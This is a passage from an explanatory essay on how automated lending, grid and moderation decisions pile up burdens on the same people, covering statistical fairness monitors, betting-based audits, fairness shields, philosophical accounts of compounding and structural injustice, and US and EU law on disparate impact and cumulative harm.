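If a utility has a record of every household's outages, it can find the cumulative burden by adding up the hours. It needs statistics only to judge whether a gap between groups comes from its system or from chance. An auditor who can see only some of the decisions also needs statistics to estimate the burden. Continuous monitoring makes it harder to rule out chance, because each look at the data is another opportunity to mistake a random gap for bias.

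### Why a weekly test eventually raises a false alarm

Suppose a lender decides on 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y every week, and each applicant has a 60% chance of approval. An analyst compares the two groups' approvals each week with a standard significance test at the 5% level. A fair lender fails this test about one week in twenty, which means two or three false alarms in an average year. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

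Each week, the analyst could instead test all the decisions made since the start. Each test shares most of its data with the one before, so the tests tend to be right or wrong together, but the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 32% after a year and nearly half after ten years. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues proved in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) that this kind of error is certain in the long run. If someone recalculates a standard 95% confidence interval after every toss of a fair coin, the interval will eventually exclude the true value, because it shrinks slightly faster than the largest swings in the average do.

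Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues found the same problem in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) when they tested models trained on real credit and census data. Repeating a standard test on successive batches sometimes detected an unfair model sooner than their own method did, but only at settings where it also flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time.

One simple correction halves the permitted false-alarm rate at each test, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding 5%. By the tenth test the permitted rate is about 0.005%, so a bias that starts late may go unnoticed for a long time.

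### A running estimate with an error bound

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a deployed system's decisions one by one and keeps an updated estimate of how fair they have been. To compare approval rates, the monitor designed by Henzinger and colleagues matches each decision about someone in X with one about someone in Y. The pair scores 1 if the lender approved only the person from X, −1 if it approved only the person from Y, and 0 if both got the same answer. The average score estimates the gap in approval rates, and after n pairs the monitor updates it like this:

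new average = old average + (new score − old average) ÷ n.

It then adds and subtracts an error bound. The paper gives one formula for someone who will look once and a wider one for someone who will look after every decision. With the second, there is a 95% chance that the interval contains the true gap at every moment, however long the monitor runs. The formulas give these bounds, in percentage points:

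| Pairs of decisions | Bound for a single look | Bound for continuous watching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±27 | ±57 |
| 1,000 | ±8.6 | ±19 |
| 10,000 | ±2.7 | ±6.2 |
| 100,000 | ±0.9 | ±2.0 |

Continuous monitoring needs about five times as much data for the same precision. If the true gap were five points, the interval would typically exclude zero after about 15,000 pairs, which would take the lender in the example three years to collect.

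In tests on simulated lending and college admissions, the monitor took just 13 to 54 millionths of a second per update, but those tests used only the narrower, single-look bounds. The method also assumes that the system's underlying probabilities never change, so if a lender changed its policy, the monitor would average data from before and after the change.

The monitor needs far more data if a hidden factor affects many decisions in a row. For example, a system might approve 90% of applicants in one mode and 10% in another, and switch only rarely. Someone who watched only one mode could become confident in the wrong long-run approval rate. To guard against this, the monitor needs an upper limit on the "mixing time", roughly the number of steps until the system's starting state has little effect on its behavior.

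In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, that limit was about 170,000 steps. The monitor would have needed about a trillion observations to estimate the gap in approval rates to within ten percentage points. A simpler measure, which compares how often each group both applies and gets a loan, would have required four billion observations, or 4,000 years of data from a lender that generated a million a year. After 700 million steps the estimate had almost settled, but the error bound still included every possible value.

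### Betting against fairness

The test that Chugg and colleagues propose treats the audit as a game. A gambler who suspects the lender of favouring X starts with $1 and bets on each pair of applicants before the lender decides. After each pair,

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ × (decision for X − decision for Y)),

where an approval counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and λ is the share of her money that she stakes. If λ is 0.5, her capital grows by half when only the applicant from X gets a loan, and halves when only the applicant from Y does. It stays the same when both get the same answer. If the first five pairs are a win, a tie, a win, a loss and a win, her capital goes from $1 to $1.50, $1.50, $2.25, $1.13 and $1.69.

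If the lender treats the groups equally, the auditor is as likely to win as to lose, so she gains nothing on average. If it approves 80% of X and 50% of Y, she wins on 40% of pairs and loses on 10%. Her capital then typically reaches $20 after about 32 pairs, and she raises the alarm.

The $20 threshold is the starting $1 divided by the permitted false alarm rate of 5%. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the chance were higher, gamblers who planned to stop at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, which a fair game does not allow. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every decision and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

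The size of the bet matters. If the lender approves 60% of X and 55% of Y, the gambler wins on 27% of pairs and loses on 22%. Staking half her money each time would typically ruin her, because a loss costs more than a win restores, and the auditor would probably miss a real bias. Staking about a tenth would take her to $20 in roughly 1,200 pairs. She doesn't know the gap in advance, so the method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts its size and direction based on the results so far, which takes longer.

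Even allowing for that learning, the betting test should need far fewer decisions than the 15,000 pairs the monitor needed for the same gap. The monitor's bound is conservative because it doesn't depend on how much the decisions actually vary. But the monitor also estimates the size of the gap, while the gambler's capital mainly shows the strength of the evidence.

The betting test can also detect a gap that opens later. In one experiment, the researchers switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, and the test detected the change while keeping its false alarm rate within the limit. The test may miss a gap that opens and then closes again.

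So far the gambler has bet on single decisions, which don't show who has borne the most burden. But the method accepts any score between 0 and 1, so a platform could draw one random user from each group every day and score that user 1 if they have three or more strikes and 0 otherwise. The gambler would then be betting on a difference in cumulative burden. Chugg and colleagues tested the method on models' predictions rather than running totals, so this use is still untested.

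### What a monitor can and cannot establish

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues identify which questions a monitor can answer, using coin tosses to represent decisions. A monitor that records every toss can calculate the exact share of heads so far just by keeping a running average, with no assumptions about the coins.

Without assumptions about the future, no monitor can determine a system's long-run behavior from its record so far. Suppose a coin always lands tails but may switch, at some unknown toss, to always landing heads. The long-run share of heads is 0% if the coin never switches and 100% if it does, but the record before any switch is the same in both cases. Similarly, ten years of equal treatment by a lender cannot rule out a new policy tomorrow.

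Between these extremes, the answer depends on what the auditor is willing to assume.

| Assumption about the system | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The record so far |
| The chance of approval never changes | The chance of approval, now and in the long run |
| It moves between visible states with fixed probabilities | The present and a limited number of future decisions |
| The states are hidden, but the mixing time has a known limit | The long-run average |
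| Each outcome shifts the chance of approval by a known amount | The present chance of approval |

The last assumption suits lending, where decisions change borrowers' credit scores. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that tracks the gap between two groups' average scores as loans go out. The monitor adds up the known changes and subtracts them from each new applicant's score to estimate the group's starting average. It then adds them back to estimate the current average.

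For instance, if a repayment raises a score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, then 300 repayments and 100 defaults raise the average score of a 1,000-person group by 7.5 points. The monitor subtracts this change from an applicant's current score, so a score of 620 counts as a reading of 612.5 for the starting average. With enough readings, the monitor can estimate the starting average well and add 7.5 to get the current average.

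This requires knowing how large the changes are. If defaults had no effect on scores, the true rise would be 22.5 points and the monitor's adjustment would be 15 points too small. The lending models described earlier differed on this effect.

### Audits that allow a small gap

A regulator may decide to tolerate a small gap. In the betting test, the gambler can subtract the tolerance from each result and split her dollar between two games, one for each direction of bias. The auditor raises the alarm if either half grows to $20. The number of decisions needed depends on how far the true gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, detecting a gap of six points takes at least 25 times as many decisions as detecting a gap of ten.

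Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a different method with the same tolerance. Their auditor sends cases to a model one at a time and compares how well the answers fit two explanations, one in which the gap is within the tolerance and one in which it is above. The audit needs less evidence to find compliance than to find a violation. It finds compliance when the first explanation fits 4.75 times as well as the second, and a violation when the second fits 16 times as well as the first.

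The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. The researchers ran each audit 20 times with up to 4,000 queries. The table covers the better-trained model for each of two census datasets, one from California and the widely used Adult dataset. "Raw scores" are the numbers a model produces before turning them into probabilities.

| Dataset and measure | True gap, in points | Average queries, decisions only | Average queries, raw scores | Correct verdicts, decisions only |
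|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 77 | 100% |
| California, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 708 | 75% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 2,512 | 20% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 3,329 | 70% |

No run in this table ended in a wrong verdict, but some ended without one. Gaps near the limit were the hardest to judge. Using raw scores cut the number of queries by more than half for demographic parity, but made a verdict less likely on California's equal opportunity measure. A gap in average raw scores also doesn't prove a gap in decisions, or vice versa.

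Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared these audits with a single check at the end of the budget and found that the single check was more often correct. It was right every time on the Adult equal opportunity measure, which is unsurprising because it used all 3,362 relevant cases, the same ones that defined the true gap. When an auditor can get all the records, counting them is better than testing them one by one.

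The choice of measure mattered even more than the method. A model trained to satisfy demographic parity on the Adult data had a gap of 0.4 points on that measure but 32 points on equal opportunity. The researchers don't guarantee their method's error rates, so a regulator would need to calibrate it before basing penalties on it.

### Shields that change decisions

A monitor can only raise an alarm, but *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes software, called a shield, that can also overrule the decision-maker. The shield receives each person's group, the recommended decision and a number for how undesirable it would be to change it. It then makes the final decision, so that the gap between groups is within a set limit at the end of a period, such as a quarter.

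Suppose the limit is ten percentage points and one application remains. The lender has approved 60 of 100 people in X (60%) and 49 of 99 in Y (49.5%). The shield then has to decide by the applicant's group, whatever the merits of the application. If the applicant is from Y, it has to approve the loan, because 50 approvals out of 100 give a gap of exactly ten points and 49 give eleven. If the applicant is from X, it has to refuse, because an approval would widen the gap to 10.9 points.

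The shield tries to avoid such forced choices by working backwards from the end of the period. It calculates which approval counts would meet the limit, then how to reach them from every earlier position with the lowest expected penalty for changing decisions. Changing a borderline decision now might carry a penalty of 1, while waiting leaves a 30% chance of having to reverse a clear-cut decision later, with a penalty of 5. The expected penalty for waiting is 1.5, so the shield changes the borderline decision now. These calculations require a forecast of future applicants. A poor forecast increases the penalties but doesn't break the fairness guarantee.

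*Fairness Shields* reports that the decisions lost little value in most tests. The loss was larger when the limit was tighter and smaller when the original model was already fairly balanced, because a tighter limit or a wider initial gap means more decisions have to change. If a lender would approve 600 of 1,000 people in X and 500 of 1,000 in Y, limiting the gap to five points requires changing at least 50 decisions, or 2.5% of the total. A one-point limit requires changing at least 90.

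One objection is that the next applicant bears the consequences of decisions about other people. The last applicant from X might have received the loan a week earlier, and refusing it does nothing for the people from Y whom the lender had already turned away. This objection is strong when each person applies only once, but much weaker on a power grid, where decisions affect the same households every day and relief goes to those that lost power before, as it did with the outage tally in the simulation by Kody and colleagues.

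A lender can reduce the problem by changing only borderline decisions, where the model hardly distinguishes between applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two other options. The lender could adjust the cut-offs slightly throughout the period, or let the shield act only when the chance of ending within the limit falls below, say, 95%. The second option interferes less but no longer guarantees the result.

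A shield that restarts every quarter could also repeat the lender's problem from the earlier example, in which each year was fair but the two-year total was not. The paper's periodic shields are meant to keep the whole record within the limit at the end of every period, but their guarantee can fail if one group rarely appears. Even a successful shield controls only the gap between groups, so one person in Y could still receive all of that group's refusals.

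### What data does a monitor need?

To compare groups, a monitor needs to know each person's group. Many organisations don't collect people's race, religion or disability, and some are not allowed to. They can estimate group membership, for example by inferring race from surname and address, but errors hide part of the gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group X and 50% from group Y, the groups are equally large, and the estimate puts 20% of each group in the other. The apparent approval rates are 58% and 52%, so a ten-point gap looks like a six-point gap, and detecting it takes nearly three times as much data. An estimate based on address can also exaggerate a gap if the lender tends to refuse people from poor neighbourhoods.

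A cumulative measure needs a way to link one person's decisions over time. This is easy when the decisions all concern one platform account, and harder when a person moves, changes their name or applies to several offices. Linking errors can hide the people with the heaviest burdens. For example, a database that splits certain surnames in two might also keep two files on the same person, so that someone with four refusals looks like two people with two each.

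Measuring equal opportunity also requires outcomes for the people the system refused, which are missing because of the selective labels problem: outcomes are observed only for people the system accepted. Cano and colleagues point out that the standard model of lending assumes that everyone's ability to repay becomes known. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it can be measured from people's groups and the system's decisions alone.

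A monitor that reads only current requests would miss people who have stopped using the system. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than others. If frustrated users give up, the company collects even less speech like theirs, and the service may get worse for those who stay.

Finally, lenders would have to combine their records to measure systemic failure, because none of them can see it alone.

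### The conflict with privacy

The records that would reveal a cumulative burden could do serious harm if they leaked, and they could also add to the burden. For example, a cautious lender who saw a list of people whom every other lender had refused might refuse them for being on it.

Replacing names with codes protects privacy only a little. Organisations have to use the same code for the same person to match their records, and whoever controls the codes may be able to reverse them. Cryptographic methods can do better by letting lenders count the people who appear on all their lists without showing each other the lists. That would give a regulator the total, but someone would still have to supply sensitive data to break it down by group.

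Published totals can also identify people when the numbers are small. A common protection is to add random noise to the totals, which still leaves large problems visible. In the earlier example of five lenders, noise of around ten people would hide the three applicants whom all five refused when they decided independently, but would barely change the total of 2,000 whom all five refused when they shared a model. The noise would also hide a burden that fell only on a few families in one village.

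An organisation can reduce the risk by keeping a running total for each person and deleting the details of each decision. The grid program's discounted tally needs only one number per place. But nobody can later recalculate the total with a different time window or discount rate, or check whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

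## Who answers for a burden that no single decision caused?

The grid operator in the first example cut off District A ten times, each time for a sound reason. A monitor could prove that A bore the whole burden, but that would not settle whether the operator had wronged anyone. The operator could reply that its cost estimates were accurate and that an accurate decision wrongs nobody. A lender could say the same when it refuses someone who really would default.

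### Adding to an earlier injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, tests that reply with the example of Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices its policies accurately will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse her, but it uses the abuse as its reason for charging more, and so adds a financial loss to the harm she has suffered.

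Hellman concludes that we have a reason not to do something if it will compound an earlier injustice. An act compounds an injustice if the decision-maker takes the injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason for acting and the act deepens or prolongs the harm. Hellman interprets direct effects broadly. In one example, Aliyah lacks job skills because her school was unjustly underfunded. Hellman thinks an employer that rejects her for lacking those skills compounds the injustice, even though it doesn't consider her school.

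More accurate data would help only some of these people. If biased managers gave women low ratings, the records are wrong, and correcting them removes the problem. If discrimination lowered someone's pay, the pay record is correct, and a more accurate model will still put them at a disadvantage.

Switching to other data may not help either. Hellman imagines Darnell, who earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using salary, and machine learning selects credit history, health and marital status instead. Discrimination may have damaged all three. Hellman suggests telling the software to look for predictors that reduce the disparity. If good ones exist, accuracy should fall only slightly. A large drop would suggest that the useful predictors also reflect the earlier injustice.

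Other reasons can outweigh this one. Someone may leave a violent partner even if the partner is violent because he was once a victim himself. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending, the principle may help only people who fall just short of the standard. But she thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary rate and spread the cost.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 are victims of abuse. The accurate premium is $500 a year for them and $300 for everyone else. A single premium of $304 would bring in the same total. But if a rival keeps charging $300, the other 980 customers have a reason to leave, and the insurer will lose $196 a year on each of the 20 who stay. Hellman therefore thinks a law that binds every insurer may be necessary. She cites a count of 42 US states that already ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

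A decision-maker will rarely know for certain that an injustice caused a particular fact about someone. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to take the injustice into account gets weaker as the causal link becomes less likely.

The principle doesn't cover every cumulative burden. District A lost power because an outage cost less there than anywhere else. If businesses stayed away because banks once refused to lend there, the operator compounded an injustice from the first cut. If A has fewer shops by chance, the first nine cuts look more like misfortunes than injustices, and the principle gives no clear reason to object to a tenth. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune.

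### Patterns between groups

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, also denies that accuracy settles the matter, but for a different reason. He argues that inequality does more harm when it follows visible social divisions such as race. Employers start to treat race as a guide to skill, people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, and the employers' guess comes true. When groups live and socialise separately, one person's failure also leaves their neighbours with fewer contacts and opportunities. And when a group carries a stigma, other people tend to see its troubles as normal or deserved, and do less about them.

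Accurate selection keeps such a pattern going, because people who had fewer chances in the past tend to have fewer qualifications now. This would be true even if an employer knew who would do the job best. Real predictions make the pattern worse, because people from a disadvantaged group who would excel tend to have less in common with others who would excel. A model therefore rates their chances lower, much as a lender underrates a reliable borrower with a short credit history.

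Hellman objects to a wrong done to one person, which depends on that person's past, while Eidelson objects to the future effects on society. Eidelson's objection would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently. If easier credit led many Black borrowers to default and lose their homes, it would even support the original, stricter lending criteria, although they approved fewer Black applicants. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled the same danger as a fall in a group's average credit score.

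Eidelson also doubts that compounding an injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test and releases those with a low risk of violence. One man fails because the abuse he suffered as a child affected his personality. Eidelson thinks the state owes him the same as any other prisoner who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous. He suggests that Amy's case troubles people because the insurer seems to accept domestic abuse as just another number. Using the personality test doesn't suggest that the state accepts child abuse in this way, because the test would be equally useful in a world without it.

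Hellman replied that the wrong remains regardless of what the act expresses, and that the two of them may have different intuitions. The prisoner example does not settle the disagreement, because public safety could outweigh Hellman's reason in that case. Someone could support keeping the man in prison and still accept that the reason exists.

A third concern in Eidelson's article comes closest to cumulative burden. Many people think it is worse to harm someone who is already badly off through no fault of their own, whatever the cause. Eidelson calls this a worry about "piling more burdens onto the same people". He gives it only a supporting role in discrimination law, because it has no clear connection to social groups, and because an employer might help the worst-off more by giving them money than by changing its hiring rules. These are good reasons not to base discrimination law on this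 worry, but they are a much weaker answer to someone in District A who asks why the tenth cut had to fall there too.

The three concerns don't always occur together. For instance, the US Supreme Court heard a challenge to a minimum height for prison guards, which excluded far more women than men. No earlier injustice made women shorter, but the rule still kept many of them out of a mostly male job.

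| Case | Does it add to an earlier injustice? | Does it sustain a pattern between social groups? | Does it burden people who are already badly off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth power cut in District A, where the mix of residents matches the rest of the city | Only if an injustice explains why outages cost least there | No | Yes, if nine outages have left them worse off than others |
| A lender refuses Darnell because of his low pay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
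| A height rule excludes women from prison jobs | No | Yes | Only some of them |
| A filter gives someone a third false strike | Only if the first two were unjust and not just mistaken | Only if the errors follow group lines | Yes, if the first two did them harm |

### When everyone has behaved acceptably

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young began with cases in which no single person's choice seems wrong. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy can't find an affordable apartment near her job, so she spends her savings on a car and looks farther away. She finds a place, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. The landlords and agents she deals with all follow the law and ordinary business practice, yet she may end up homeless.

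Young calls it structural injustice when many people pursue acceptable aims under accepted rules and together leave others exposed to serious deprivation. She argues that everyone who takes part in the process shares responsibility for it, including people nobody could fairly blame. This responsibility concerns future action, and people meet it by working with others to change the process. How much they should do depends on their power, privileges, stake in change and ability to organise.

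Such a claim needs more than a measure of inequality. Eidelson quotes an earlier essay in which Young also requires a plausible account of how people's positions in society produce the pattern. A Gini coefficient for power cuts shows only that some districts lost power for more hours than others. The account would have to be something like Alison Silverstein's explanation of the Texas blackouts, that the wiring tends to put poorer households on circuits without a hospital.

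In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that responsibility without blame lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to help change a system this year and does nothing, they should be open to blame next year. Otherwise they could ignore the duty forever without being at fault.

Young's account fits the five lenders that share a credit model, since none of them can see that the other four have refused the same people. The company that sells the model has the most power to change this, followed by the lenders. The lenders might reasonably say at first that they didn't know, but not after a regulator shows them their combined refusals.

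The account fits the grid operator less well, because the operator made every decision and kept every record. None of the ten cuts alone caused the unequal total. The cause was someone's decision to have the software pick the cheapest cut each day and ignore earlier ones. In its reply about accuracy, the operator defends the ten cuts but not that decision. To defend the decision, the operator would have to argue that sharing the outages was not worth an extra $56,000, and people in District A could fairly ask to hear that argument.

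### What a disparate-impact claim examines

Courts can examine a choice of that kind under discrimination law. In a disparate-impact case, the court looks at a policy and its results, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the decision-maker meant to discriminate. The US Supreme Court accepted such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned an employer's diploma and test requirements. Until 2026, the official commentary on federal credit rules described the same legal standard for lenders.

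Suppose a lender accepts only people who have lived at the same address for two years, and this excludes 30% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The lender has to show that the rule serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. Even if it does, the rule is unlawful if the lender could meet that need equally well while excluding fewer Black applicants, perhaps by looking at rent payments.

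Hellman and Eidelson can both support this test, Hellman because it screens out policies that compound an injustice without a strong enough reason, and Eidelson because it helps break up the pattern.

But the test applies to one organisation's policy at a time, not to the total burden on a person. If five lenders each have a policy that passes, someone they all refuse has no claim based on the five refusals together. The burden must also fall disproportionately on a protected group. People whose surnames a database always splits in two could bring a claim only if such names are much more common in, say, one ethnic group.

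The test also requires little sacrifice from the organisation. Eidelson distinguishes a weaker version, in which a policy is acceptable if it best serves the organisation's ordinary goals, from a stronger one, in which the benefit must be large enough to justify the harm. The old credit commentary was closer to the weaker version, because an alternative had to meet the lender's need just as well as the existing policy. A similar test for power cuts would not have helped District A, since sharing the outages equally cost 5.6% more.

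The result can depend on how many rounds of lending the court considers. In the lending example with 1,000 applicants, the lower cut-off left the lender $30,000 behind after two rounds but would have put it ahead after a third. A court that considered only the first round would find that the fairer policy failed to meet the lender's need, but it might find the opposite if it considered all three.

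### Why US credit rules dropped the test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has banned discrimination by lenders since 1974. At first it covered only sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, age and other traits. Regulation B, which sets out the Act's detailed rules, recognised disparate impact from 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers the regulation. Its 2026 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, removes the disparate impact test and adds a statement that the Act does not recognise such claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the proposal, but it adopted the proposal unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

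The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of ECOA does not support disparate-impact claims. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race and the other listed traits. The 1977 regulation relied entirely on congressional reports, one of which said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and the CFPB now considers that basis insufficient.

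Opponents answered that "on the basis of" can refer to consequences, and that the Supreme Court used the phrase in *Griggs*. They also pointed out that ECOA lets courts setting punitive damages consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that this provision could refer to different degrees of intent.

The same 2015 case supports a better objection. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans, like ECOA, forbids discrimination without mentioning consequences, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that a neighbouring clause protects property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this clause would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA has no such clause. Its exceptions, such as one that allows some credit-scoring systems to consider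 age, excuse conduct that would otherwise be intentional discrimination.

That difference is real but a narrow basis for reading two such similar prohibitions in opposite ways. The CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser clause well after the original section. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that have held that ECOA covers disparate impact and two others that have assumed it, but notes that none analysed the text closely.

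The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB worries that lenders will consider race when they design policies, to avoid being sued, and will drop new products that could have expanded credit. Opponents replied that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing this, and that lending to one person need not mean denying a loan to another. Their strongest practical point is that intent is especially hard to prove in automated lending. One commenter on the CFPB's side argued that there is no clear evidence that disparate-impact claims improve access to credit.

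Under the new rule, a lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. A feedback loop usually involves no such intention. Suppose a lender's software refuses people with thin credit files, and the refusals keep their files thin. On the CFPB's reading, this loop does not violate ECOA however long it continues, even if the lender had a fairer method that worked equally well.

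### What still applies in the United States

The change does not bind the courts, which have the final word on what ECOA means. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains that borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Act if they persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026 to overturn the rule, arguing that the CFPB exceeded its authority, contradicted the Act and did not respond properly to comments. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

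In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, this one in Massachusetts. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups brought it, and NCLC is among their lawyers. The same day, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing.

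Enforcement has also weakened. Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices many nonbank lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal discrimination law (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

Borrowers keep more protection on mortgages and other home loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact. In January 2026 the US housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not change the Act or the Supreme Court's reading of it. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers now depend mostly on state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, though not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. NCLC considers the laws of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New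 York strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that a decision with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to cover discriminatory effects.

These remaining laws may limit the effect of the federal change. One commenter told the CFPB that banks were unlikely to reorganise their compliance programmes much, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. A lender that already checks its mortgage policies for disparate impact can check its car loans the same way. But a company that makes only personal loans, in a state with a weak law, has little legal reason to start checking its loans.

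### European duties to keep watching

The EU's AI Act (2024) addresses feedback loops in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores people for credit, screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Under Article 15, if such a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training data for bias, particularly where a system's outputs affect future inputs.

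Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring.

Together these provisions could catch the loop between refusals and thin credit files, at least if the developer retrains its model on the results. They would do less for District A, because the invented grid software did not learn and its outputs did not affect its inputs. Monitoring under Article 72 checks whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, which do not include keeping a running total of each person's or district's burden.

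Article 27 of the Act comes closer to addressing cumulative burden. It requires public bodies, and companies that score people for credit, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, and how long and how often they will use it. A benefits agency that planned to check every claimant each month could use this information to estimate how many innocent people it would flag in three years. But the article exempts systems that manage critical infrastructure, including electricity supply.

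Content moderation falls mainly under the Digital Services Act. Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they have to assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to free expression and to protection from discrimination. They have to consider how their moderation systems contribute to these risks, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

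This duty applies to a whole service rather than one removal or rule, so it would cover a pattern of false strikes against one group. But the platform has a lot of freedom in how it measures the problem, and outsiders can't use the EU's moderation database to count strikes per user. The largest platforms also have to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each official EU language. Arabic is not an official EU language, so these figures would not reveal errors like those BSR found in May 2021.

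### When environmental reviews had to add up small harms

For over 40 years, with one interruption, US environmental rules explicitly required officials to add up small harms. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider each project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever was responsible for them. The regulations covered serious harm that can come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time. They also barred agencies from making a project look insignificant by dividing it into small parts.

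Suppose ten builders each want to drain 1% of a wetland. If an agency considered each application separately, it would find ten small effects. Under the 1978 rule, an agency reviewing the tenth application had to consider the combined loss of 10%, even if other agencies had approved the first nine.

A similar rule would have required the grid operator to record, before the sixth cut, that District A had already lost power five times and the other districts had not lost it at all. The operator could still have chosen A to save $4,000, but it would have known about the earlier cuts when it did. The environmental law likewise allowed an agency to approve a project after finding serious cumulative harm.

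The duty was also hard to define. An agency had to decide how far back to look, how large an area to cover and which future projects were likely enough to count, and opponents of a project could challenge each choice in court. The tenth builder might object to being judged for what the first nine did, like the last applicant in the loan example, whose rejection kept the gap between groups within its limit.

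The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, removed the reference to cumulative effects in 2020, during President Trump's first term, arguing that it caused confusion and delay. The Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, the council withdrew all its environmental review regulations. The Act still requires agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of a project. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency reviewing a railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate oil projects that the railway might encourage. An older ruling, *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), requires an agency to consider related proposals together if several are before it at once. That requirement would apply more easily to ten applications made in the same month than to ten spread over a decade.

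New Jersey's permit rule for polluting facilities, described earlier, goes further than the federal duty ever did because it can require regulators to refuse a permit.

### Who has to add up burdens across organisations?

In the EU, the board of national regulators that oversees the Digital Services Act works with the Commission on a yearly report about the most prominent and recurrent risks that large platforms have identified. The report can show that several platforms have the same problem, but not whether the same people lost their accounts on all of them.

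The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most US mortgage lenders to report each application, its result and the applicant's race. Anyone can use the public data to compare refusal rates across lenders, but the data do not identify applicants, so five refusals could belong to one person or to five. Credit bureaus' files on individuals usually show whether someone has applied to several lenders and which loans they received, but not the refusals. A bureau could estimate how many people apply repeatedly without getting a loan, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not require it to.

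Small-business loans will have a weaker public record than the CFPB once planned. A 2010 law requires lenders to report on their applications from small businesses. In May 2026, the CFPB removed prices and reasons for refusal from the information lenders must submit (*12 CFR Part 1002*). It described the removed requirements as unnecessary burdens that would raise the cost of credit. The CFPB requires lenders to comply with the reduced version from 1 January 2028. Researchers will then be able to see that several lenders refused similar businesses, but not whether those lenders gave the same reason. A shared reason would have been a useful clue that the lenders relied on the same data or model.

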